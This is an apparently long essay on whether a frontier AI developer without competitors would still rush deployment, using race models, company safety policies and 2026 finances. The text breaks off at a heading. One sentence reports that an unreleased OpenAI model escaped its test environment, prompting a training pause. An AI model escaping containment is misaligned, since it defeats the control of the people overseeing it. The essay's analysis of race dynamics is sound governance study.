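# Would an AI developer without competitors still rush?

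## What is meant by a race, a sole developer and rushed deployment

A frontier developer is an organisation that builds the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of its time. In late 2026 the leading ones are the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. People who run such companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, often say that competition forces them to move faster than is safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make the risks of AI worse, and argued that companies could slow down together without giving up their commercial advantage.

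"Commercial incentives" covers two things. A company may hurry because a rival would otherwise take its customers, or because it earns no revenue until it releases a product. Only the second reason applies to a sole developer, meaning a frontier developer with no rival near enough to affect its decisions, so it is an open question whether a sole developer would slow down at all.

The answer matters because some proposals for making AI safer work by removing rivals. Governments could merge the leading projects into one, or hold the others back so that one developer gains a long lead (its time advantage over the next developer, usually given in months). If rivalry causes the rush, we should expect a developer without close rivals to spend some of the extra months on testing. If money, reputation, a sense of mission or the fear of future rivals causes it, the merged project will rush about as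 much as the separate projects did. Rules that bind a developer whether or not it has competitors would then be more promising, such as the compulsory audits and "speed limits" that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants in legislation. Rivalry may also explain only part of the rush, in which case it matters how large that part is.

Race dynamics are the pressure to go faster that comes from what rivals do, or from what a developer expects them to do. A company that drops a month of testing because a competitor has announced a launch date is responding to race dynamics, even if it stands to lose only a few customers. The contest effect is the part of a developer's haste that comes from wanting to win a prize that only one party can have. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the largest such prize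 that people have in mind, which is world domination. Some believe that the first country to build artificial general intelligence, AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people, could achieve it.

### Four decisions that a developer can hurry

A developer decides when to train a model, when to use the finished model inside the company, when to release it to customers, and when to let it help build its successor. Deployment means putting a model to use, whether inside the company or through release.

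Companies make these decisions separately. In November 2026 Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5.2, to customers. According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), the company announced in the same month that it had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and that it would require a 14-day wait before a new frontier model could help improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before models are used this way. OpenAI's safety document for its GPT-6.2 models has separate headings for internal deployment and AI self-improvement, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Release can also happen in stages. Google gave its Gemini 4 Argon model to partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public on 13 October.

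A developer can delay one decision, such as releasing a model, without slowing down overall. If it keeps a strong model to itself, it looks patient from outside but may be working faster than ever. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, on the weeks when only OpenAI's staff could use the model GPT-6 Astra. Sottiaux called it "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available", and wrote that the productivity gain had let the company bring some of its plans forward by six months.

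Rivalry probably does not affect all four decisions equally either. The risk of losing customers most directly affects the decision to release. A sole developer's customers have nowhere else to go, so it could hold a product back for a long time while still training models and using them internally at full speed. Anyone who looked only at its release dates would conclude that having no rivals had made it careful.

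### Too fast for whom?

Deployment is rushed if it comes earlier, or with less testing, than some benchmark. The benchmark is usually either what the developer itself would choose if delay gave no advantage to a rival, or what the public would choose. People who argue about races often switch between the two.

An example with invented figures shows how far apart they can be. Suppose that a finished model has an 8% chance of causing a serious accident if its developer releases it at once, and that each month of testing halves the chance. The accident would do $10 billion of damage. The developer would bear $2 billion of that, in lawsuits and lost business, and other people would bear $8 billion. Each month of testing then saves the following amounts in expected damage (the fall in the chance of an accident, multiplied by the cost of one):

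| Month of testing | Chance of an accident | Saving to the developer | Saving to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8% falls to 4% | $80 million | $400 million |
| Second | 4% falls to 2% | $40 million | $200 million |
| Third | 2% falls to 1% | $20 million | $100 million |
| Fourth | 1% falls to 0.5% | $10 million | $50 million |

Suppose the developer has no rival and each month of delay costs it $30 million in postponed profit. It tests for two months and then stops, because a third month of testing would save it only $20 million. If a rival also takes $60 million worth of its customers for every month it waits, delay costs $90 million a month. Even the first month of testing would save less than that, so the developer releases at once.

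The public would count the costs of delay differently. It would leave out customers who move to a rival, since they are a loss to the developer but hardly one to society. It would add what users lose while they wait for the product, say another $30 million a month. Delay would then cost $60 million a month, and the public would choose three months of testing.

So the developer with a rival releases two months too early by its own benchmark and three months too early by the public's. The sole developer necessarily meets its own benchmark but still releases a month too early by the public's. Removing the rival closes most of the gap in this example, but most of it would remain if a larger share of the damage fell on outsiders. A sole developer can also release too late for the public. If users lost $300 million for each month of waiting, the public's benchmark would be one month of testing,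 and the sole developer would still test for two.

The $8 billion in the example is an externality, meaning harm that a decision causes to people other than the decision-maker. Because others bear this harm, a developer can weigh its own costs correctly and still test too little.

A developer might also rush because it is impatient. Impatience is usually measured by the discount rate, which is how much less a benefit is worth to someone for each month or year it is delayed. At a discount rate of 1% a month, $100 million that arrives in a year is worth about $89 million now. A developer with a high discount rate will dislike delay even if it has no competitors.

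The hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 1% a month comes to about 11% over a year. A hazard can be a reason to deploy slowly or quickly, depending on its source. If the danger comes from the new model, more testing before deployment may lower it. But waiting prolongs exposure to dangers from other sources, such as a disease that the model might help cure.

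### Three ways to have no rival

A developer can count as having no competitors if nobody is close behind, if nobody else is able to compete, or if it believes that nobody is competing. These situations are easy to confuse, but a developer might behave differently in each.

OpenAI came closest to having no near rival. Its model GPT-4, released in March 2023, topped a broad index of AI capabilities for roughly a year, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. But such a leader still faces the threat of entry, the chance that a new rival will appear if the leader slows down. Its lead comes partly from its own speed, so it may feel that it has to keep moving fast to stay ahead.

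An exclusive legal right, such as a patent, removes that worry for as long as the right lasts. A single state project could do the same if it covered everyone able to build the technology. The best-known proposal for a state project would not remove the worry. In 2024, as Rendall and colleagues recount, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" whose declared purpose was to race to artificial general intelligence. Such a programme might leave only one developer in the United States, but it would have been founded to beat another country.

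A developer's beliefs about its rivals matter because it acts on them. It cannot see what other companies have built but not released, so it may relax while a hidden competitor catches up, or hurry to beat one that is not really trying. Something like the second case may be happening between countries. Rendall and colleagues write that a narrative of a race with China has taken hold in the United States, but they judge that China does not so far appear bent on racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). If they are right, part of the American hurry is a response to a race that China has not joined.

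The reason a developer has no competitors also affects what we can learn from its rushing. If a developer rushes even though an exclusive right keeps others out of the market, fear of rivals cannot be the reason, which leaves motives such as money or mission. A developer that only has a head start could be rushing for any of these reasons, including fear of rivals.

### How close the leading developers are in late 2026

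No frontier developer today is without rivals in any of these ways. The broadest measure of the gap between developers is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous high by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, so five points equal around four months of progress at that rate. But by 19 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which matched Fable 5.2 on the index (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*). A gap in scores between released models is a poor guide to the lead in months when a rival's next model is nearly ready.

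Google is close behind. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, when the two best models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, stood at 169. At the same rate of progress, a three-point gap is about ten weeks. In a separate ranking from mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon just behind them at 60 points and another Anthropic model at 59.

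Which developer is ahead also depends on the kind of work. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering.

Leads have become much shorter since GPT-4's year at the top. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Between February 2024 and July 2026, first place changed hands 17 times and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to the news site The Decoder.

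The gap with China is larger, and estimates of it vary. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 (range: four to 14 months). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the gap between the two countries' best models has almost closed. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models that anyone can download with the best that companies sell. On 3 December, the strongest downloadable model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that an Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that a few months at most usually separate the American frontier companies, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months.

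All the measured gaps are between models that the public can use. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, as Raschka points out, so one of them could have a longer lead than outsiders know. Still, a secret lead of a few more months would not make that company a sole developer, especially if its managers believed that their rivals had private models too.

### Why the evidence has to be indirect

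Nobody can test this directly by removing a frontier developer's rivals and seeing whether it slows down, and there is no frontier monopoly to observe instead.

OpenAI had a long lead in 2023 and nobody has one in 2026, but comparing the two years does not isolate the effect of a lead, because the models changed too. Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not act as agents in any coherent way, and studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of stronger ones. Whether or not he is right, a leading company that believed this had a reason to keep going that was unrelated to its rivals. What OpenAI did with its lead in 2023 is therefore weak evidence about what a company with the same lead would do now.

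Asking developers whether they would still rush without competitors helps only a little. They would have to predict how they would act in a situation none of them has been in, and a company that blames its competitors for its speed has a reason to say it would slow down without them.

The remaining evidence is indirect and comes in three kinds. The first is formal models, which describe mathematically how developers trade speed against safety. A researcher can change the number of rivals in a model and hold everything else fixed, but the result depends on the researcher's assumptions about prizes and harms. The second is the conduct of AI companies while they were ahead. This is real behaviour with real money at stake, but there are few cases, and the leader always had some reason to expect a challenger. The third is evidence from other fields and from laboratory experiments. It includes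 many more cases and real variation in the number of rivals, but it is hard to judge how far a finding from another industry applies to AI.

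## The case that competition causes the rush

On this view, a developer hurries because, if it slowed down alone, it would lose customers and influence to its rivals and the public would gain little. A less careful company would soon release a similar model anyway. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, and it called for shared safety standards. According to the news site Semafor, an Anthropic executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also suggested that no single company can slow down unless regulators step in.

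If these executives mean what they say, they should welcome a slowdown that covers everyone, and some do ask for one. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in September 2026 that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival developers. Executives commit themselves to little by making such statements when no binding rule is under consideration, so the case for this view depends more on an argument about incentives, which researchers have modeled mathematically.

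### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the best-known version of the argument that competition causes the rush. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so every precaution sets it back in the race. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability equal to the winning team's s, regardless of the other teams' safety levels, and otherwise causes a disaster.

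Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much a team dislikes losing to another. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Enmity need not involve hostility. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, point out that e can be low simply because coming first brings no great advantage.

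Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by setting its own safety below s − D. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of just under s − D, so winning in this way is worth about s − D to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The second team therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

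(1 − e)s ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants s to be as high as possible, because s is its chance of enjoying the prize. So it chooses D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues state this result without writing out the algebra, and Bova and colleagues give the same formula.

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and e = 1, so losing is worth nothing. The leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.3 without giving the second team a reason to undercut it, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.4, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.1, and it would accept a 10% chance of success over losing. With the same lead and e = 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The second team would then get 0.3 from undercutting and 0.3 from losing, so it has no reason to undercut.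 Once e is 0.3 or lower, the leader can choose full safety.

The published formula, D/e, gives the safest of the possible outcomes, so the race could be worse than it implies. If both teams choose at the same moment and the second team drops all its precautions, the leader has to keep its own at or below D to win, whatever the enmity. In the example with e = 0.5, it would then choose 0.3 instead of 0.6.

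In this model, teams rush only because each wants to be the one that wins. The size of the lead matters only relative to the enmity. A team whose lead D is at least as large as the enmity e behaves as if it had no rivals. If no team minds losing, none cuts corners, however many teams there are.

That suggests a way to reduce the rush without removing anyone from the race. Bova and colleagues study a "windfall clause", under which developers promise to give away part of any enormous profits. If every developer pledged half of such profits to causes that all of them valued as highly as their own success, the effective enmity would halve, and the leader in the first example would raise its safety from 0.3 to 0.6.

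### More teams and better information

Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens when there are more teams and when the teams know more about one another. They set each team's capability to a random number between 0 and some maximum. The table shows the chance of disaster from their formulas when e = 1 and the maximum is 2, so differences in capability can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

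| Whose capabilities the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the outcome worse in every row. When no team knows anyone's capability, each of five teams expects to win only one time in five. The danger a team adds to its own AI matters to it only if it wins, but cutting a precaution improves its chance of winning as much as it would with fewer teams. Each team therefore has less reason to be cautious as more teams join. When everyone's capability is public, extra teams make the outcome worse because they make it more likely that somebody is close behind the leader.

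Knowing more about capabilities also usually increases the danger. Two teams that know nothing about capabilities, including their own, choose full safety, so having a rival is not always enough to cause a rush. If they can see each other's capabilities, a leader with a close rival has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. But more teams and more information don't always increase the danger. If teams know only their own capability and the range of capabilities is wide, extra teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. When enmity and the range of capabilities are both low, teams can be safer if they know everyone's capability than if they know only their own.

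The leading developers of late 2026 resemble the bottom row more than the top one. Their leads are short, and public tests show roughly how short. In the model's terms, D is small and nearly known, which leaves a leader the least room for safety. Armstrong and colleagues consider encouraging groups to merge the most helpful step for people who want fewer racers.

Racing may also leave researchers knowing less about safety. In the model a team can have as much safety as it is willing to pay for, but researchers have yet to discover many of the precautions that strong AI would need. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if new models replace old ones twice as quickly, researchers can use each generation for only half as long to study how to make AI safe. They will then know less about safety when AI reaches any given level of capability, so even a developer that spends heavily on precautions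 will have worse ones to choose from. This is a strong argument against speed from any cause, but it counts against competition in particular only if a developer without rivals would move more slowly.

### Taking the rivals away

Armstrong and colleagues never consider a team on its own, but its choice is easy to work out. A lone team wins whatever its score. It gets 1 with probability s and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is s, and it chooses s = 1. This result can't be found by setting the number of teams to one in the published formulas, because they apply only when there is a second team to beat. In the example with a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, removing the rival would raise the leader's safety from 0.3 to 1 and eliminate the danger.

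This result about a sole developer follows directly from how the model is set up. In the model, safety hurts a team only by lowering its score in the race. A team pays no salaries while it tests, loses no revenue by waiting and does not care whether the prize arrives this year or in ten years. Without a race, safety has no downside, so any team that prefers success to disaster will choose as much of it as possible. The model therefore assumes that a monopolist would be careful, and a paper about races had no need to examine that assumption.

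A second assumption in the model, that the winner loses the whole prize in a disaster, makes the lone team even more careful. A real developer might lose much less, with most of the damage falling on other people.

Extending the model with invented numbers shows how these two assumptions affect its result. Suppose that the delay from full safety would reduce a lone team's prize by 20%, and the delay from half as much safety would reduce it by 10%. If a disaster still destroys the whole prize, the team chooses full safety and keeps 80%. Now suppose that a disaster would destroy only 20% of the prize. Full safety and no safety would then each leave the team with 80%. Half safety would leave it with 81% on average, because the delay leaves 90% of the prize and the 50% risk of losing a fifth of that leaves 90% of the remainder. The team therefore chooses half safety and accepts a 50% chance of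 disaster, even though it has no competitors.

The model is a coherent account of how rivalry could make developers rush even if they would all prefer to be careful. It cannot be used to estimate how much of the present rush would remain without rivalry, because it leaves out every other reason to hurry.

### A race with many rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race that gives a lone team a reason to hurry, although the paper does not discuss that case. Teams earn a little from their products in each of many rounds, and the first to finish wins a much larger prize. A team that follows safety rules pays a cost each round and moves at normal speed. A team that ignores the rules avoids the cost and moves faster, but it risks a disaster that wipes out its own earnings, and others may discover what it is doing.

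Han and colleagues simulate a population in which teams copy whichever strategies earn the most, rather than calculating the best reply to one another. Some teams are always safe, some never are, and others start out safe and then copy their opponent's last move.

Take the case in which the final prize is near and far larger than the earnings along the way, and unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. The results then depend on the chance that an unsafe team suffers a disaster:

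- Below 33%, teams earn more on average if they all ignore safety, and they do.
- Between 33% and 78%, they would all earn more by being safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads anyway.
- Above 78%, the danger is great enough that safe behaviour spreads without any outside pressure.

Han and colleagues call the middle band the dilemma zone. Adding teams widens it until the safe zone above it disappears, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team that would win.

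The same calculation applies to a team with no opponent. If it ignores safety, it collects the prize 1.5 times as fast, provided that no disaster happens. Ignoring safety is worthwhile if 1.5 multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster is more than 1, which means the risk must be below about 33%. Competition raises that limit to 78%. In this model, competition therefore causes the rush only in the dilemma zone between those two limits, because a sole developer would also rush at lower risks.

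The result depends heavily on Han and colleagues' choice to measure success by earnings per round, which makes every team impatient. Han and colleagues also count only what the teams earn, so when they call a 30% risk of disaster acceptable, they leave out everyone who is not in the race.

How developers expect their rivals to behave can matter as much as how many rivals there are. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies and finds that at moderate levels of danger, both full-speed racing and mutual restraint can be stable.

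 Two identical companies could then rush or hold back depending only on what each believed about the other.

### Company policies that make caution depend on rivals

Two leading developers have written this reasoning into their own safety rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which dangerous abilities the company tracks in its models. When OpenAI announced the April 2025 version, it said that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics, including Max Tegmark, head of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, singled out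 the sentence about rivals. The rule may not last in this form, since Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised that, whatever its rivals did, it would pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). It dropped that unconditional promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the reason. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

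An appendix ties Anthropic's conduct to its competitors' in three situations. Two involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
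| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a clearly better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic therefore promises delay both if it leads and if all its close competitors are demonstrably careful. Mowshowitz blurs this point in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which says the company commits to safety "then and only then" when it is in the lead, and refuses to be delayed by a failed attempt to match its competitors. That refusal applies to the third situation in the table, not the second.

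The table has no row for a close competitor with weak precautions, the situation in which the argument about competition is strongest. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that situation, but it clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit (Anthropic, 2026). A later version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases that the appendix does not cover.

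### Are the clauses excuses?

Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's argument about rivals an "excuse". This suspicion is hard to test, because a company that wanted to move fast for money would write much the same clause as one that sincerely feared being overtaken, and both would behave the same way while rivals were close. Still, some details of the policies are relevant to it.

The timing counts against Anthropic. It dropped its unconditional promise because of a situation that, by its own account, "has not yet arisen", though it thought the situation likely enough to prepare for. Its promise to delay when ahead also commits it to little. The promise applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence about what its competitors will soon build, and competitors keep their unreleased models secret. A company that wanted to avoid delaying could usually say, truthfully, that it was not sure what they would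 build.

Other details make the argument harder to use. If Anthropic judges that the risk from AI systems like its own is high across the industry, but goes ahead partly on the grounds that rivals pose risks anyway, it has to report how its models and precautions compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive cannot approve the decision without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. OpenAI's requirement to announce any adjustment has a similar effect. A company looking only for an excuse would have little reason to create these requirements, although each company judges for itself whether it has met them.

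A company's actions are better evidence than its words. If a company were merely using its rivals as an excuse never to stop, we would not expect it to stop while they were close. Yet Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. OpenAI says the pause hurt it competitively. This weakens the suspicion that rivals are merely an excuse, at least for OpenAI, but it also weakens the claim that no company can slow down alone. Companies can evidently still be cautious under competition once a danger is serious and embarrassing enough.

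The clauses are thus weak evidence about motives. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead is more interesting as a prediction of how the company would act if it were close to being the sole developer, though nobody has yet been able to check it.

### Rivalry or externality?

Another objection is that the root cause of the rush is an externality, meaning harm to people who are neither the seller nor the buyer, rather than competition. Competition can make products safer when buyers care about the risk. Parents pay extra for safe car seats, for example, so the companies that sell them compete to make them safer. On this argument, competition produces too little safety when the harm falls on outsiders. If AI endangered only its developers and their customers, they would have good reason to demand safety, and the problem would be much smaller. A sole developer would impose the same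 harm on outsiders, so removing its rivals would not remove the root cause.

Allan Dafoe, who studies AI governance, has replied that a race has its own externality, because whatever one competitor does to raise its chance of winning lowers the others' chances. Each competitor ignores that loss, so together they put too much into winning and too little into everything else, including their own safety. This can happen even if nobody outside the race is in danger.

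An auction in which every bidder pays, including the losers, shows how competition can cause a rush. Suppose two people bid for a prize that each values at $100. Each has a reason to outbid the other, and in equilibrium their bids add up to $100 on average. The bidding harms no third party, but the two bidders together spend the full value of a prize that a single bidder could win for almost nothing.

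Armstrong and colleagues' model supports Dafoe's reply. At e = 1, a losing team gets nothing whether the winner succeeds or causes a disaster, and the model includes no outsiders, so the winner bears the whole loss from a disaster. A leader that is ahead by 0.3 still accepts a 70% chance of disaster, which externality in the usual sense cannot explain.

Dafoe describes competitive pressure as the amount by which a little more effort raises the chance of winning. The pressure is highest when competitors are level. It is low when the result is mostly luck or one side is far ahead, because extra effort then changes little. People seem to respond to their position in something like this way. In the experiment *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants made more unsafe choices when they were behind and fewer when they were ahead.

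Both causes can operate at once, and the earlier example of a $10 billion accident can help separate them. In that example, each month of delay cost the developer $30 million in postponed profit, and the public wanted three months of testing. The next table shows how long the developer would test if it had to pay for more of the damage, and if a rival took more of its business.

| | No rival | Rival takes $60 million a month | Rival takes $200 million a month |
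|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays $2 billion of the damage | 2 months | 0 months | 0 months |
| Developer pays all $10 billion | 4 months | 3 months | 1 month |

The middle column supports those who blame externality. If the developer has to pay for all the damage, it tests for the public's three months even with the rival present, whereas removing the rival gets it to test for only two. The right-hand column supports Dafoe. In that case, a developer that pays for all the damage still tests for only one month, because waiting would lose it so much business.

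Which cause matters more in AI therefore depends on how much of the harm would fall on outsiders and how much a developer loses by coming second. In a catastrophe, outsiders would probably bear a very large share of the harm, since no company could compensate the victims of a disaster that cost more than the company was worth. That is a reason to expect some rushing, by the public's benchmark, even from a developer without competitors. If the winner gets most of the reward, coming second also means a large loss, and a developer could then rush even by its own benchmark, taking risks that it would gladly avoid if its rivals did the same.

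## The case that a sole developer would still hurry for money

A developer without rivals would still have to pay its bills, satisfy investors and earn revenue. The finances of Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 give some idea of how strong these pressures are, although both companies incurred their costs while competing.

### Bills for computing power

Anthropic published its accounts in autumn 2026 because it was about to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending. Most of this is for the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Of the total, $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months of 30 September 2026, and about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, according to *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*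 (EconoTimes, 2026). The commitments to 2030 average roughly $105 billion a year, while Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate.

The company therefore has to grow to pay its bills. Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that it owes much of the money no matter how little its customers use its models, and that many of those customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. (An S-1 is the document an American company files before it first sells shares to the public.) Anthropic told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

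OpenAI earns less and loses more. In the third quarter it had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Reports differ on how much it plans to spend on compute. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, gives $750 billion by 2030, while Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, found a figure of $856 billion in a July presentation to investors.

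Large compute commitments give a company reason to release a model sooner only if delay would leave it unable to pay, or would leave expensive chips without useful work. If Anthropic owes $8 billion for six weeks of compute, it owes that amount whether it launches a model at the start or the end of those weeks.

Neither company is close to running out of money. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. If its revenue stopped growing, it would fall about $37 billion a year short of its average commitments, and those reserves could cover the gap for almost four years (leaving aside salaries and other costs). About $213.8 billion of its total commitments are in contracts that it can end or that require payment only if certain conditions are met. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the company had raised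 $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and has $130 billion, according to press reports and a source quoted by Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. At that rate its money would last nearly three years.

So the commitments force both companies to grow over several years, but they don't force either to release a particular model this month.

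### Debt and the risk of bankruptcy

The pressure would be much greater if money ran short. Suppose a company has to repay $60 billion by the end of the year. If it releases a model now, it earns $10 billion but runs a 20% risk of an accident that destroys the company. If it tests for longer, it earns $5 billion safely.

With $80 billion in cash, the company would have $25 billion left after waiting. Releasing now would leave it with $30 billion if all went well, but $24 billion on average, so it waits. If it had only $52 billion, waiting would leave it $3 billion short and bankrupt, while releasing now would give it an 80% chance of keeping $2 billion, so it releases at once. Even without a rival, the owners accept a risk they would have refused when the company was richer, because they have little to lose.

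Anthropic has borrowed less than its commitments might suggest, because it rents most of what it uses. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment, but by 30 June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, explains that the capacity sits on other companies' balance sheets, and that those companies can finance it because Anthropic has promised to pay. A lease that Anthropic cannot cancel works much like a debt, because the payments are due on fixed dates.

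Suppliers also help finance their own customers. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that Amazon has a credit facility for Anthropic that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute. The chip-maker Nvidia will back the first phase of an OpenAI computing project with up to $105 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). The first part of that site should open by 2028, and OpenAI will need revenue to pay for it then, whether or not it still has competitors.

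### Chips that lose value

A chip loses value even when idle, because newer chips do more work for the same money. A developer that rents chips also pays for every idle month. Anthropic's longest power contracts run for 20 years, about four times as long as its chip leases. This suggests the leases last about five years, so each idle month would waste about one-sixtieth of a lease.

This pressure affects training more than release. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute for research and development and only $2.4 billion on running its models for customers. If the company finishes a model and holds it back for more testing, the research chips can start on the next one. The chips sit idle only if the company stops training. A sole developer with long leases might be quite patient about releases but still very reluctant to pause training.

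Even if the developer paused training, it could use its chips to test the models it already has or to serve customers. Anthropic was so short of capacity in the third quarter that it rented extra compute at short notice. It blamed the high price of this compute for most of its $567 million operating loss. A company in that position could save money by pausing some research and using those chips to serve customers.

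### Investors who expect growth

People who buy shares in a fast-growing company pay for profits they expect it to make later. If growth slows, the shares lose value even if the company has no competitor and is making money. By early December, Anthropic's shares were trading 45% above the price it first sold them for, so its new shareholders were expecting large future profits.

Shareholders have little power to insist on faster releases. Under the arrangements described in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. The law also requires Anthropic to balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose. Dissatisfied shareholders can sell their shares, which would hurt employees who own some, but cannot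 replace the managers.

OpenAI depends more on investors' goodwill because it spends more than it earns. Forlini reports that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's expectations. The company was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering the amount and its target valuation. A sole developer that spent more than it earned would also need to impress investors.

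Some investors have a particular interest in speed. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* announced $110 billion of new investment, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia. Both companies sell compute, so they profit from OpenAI's spending as well as its success. They would also want a sole developer to keep buying. But that developer would be by far their most important customer for this kind of compute, and could probably negotiate lower prices or more time to pay.

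### Learning from customers

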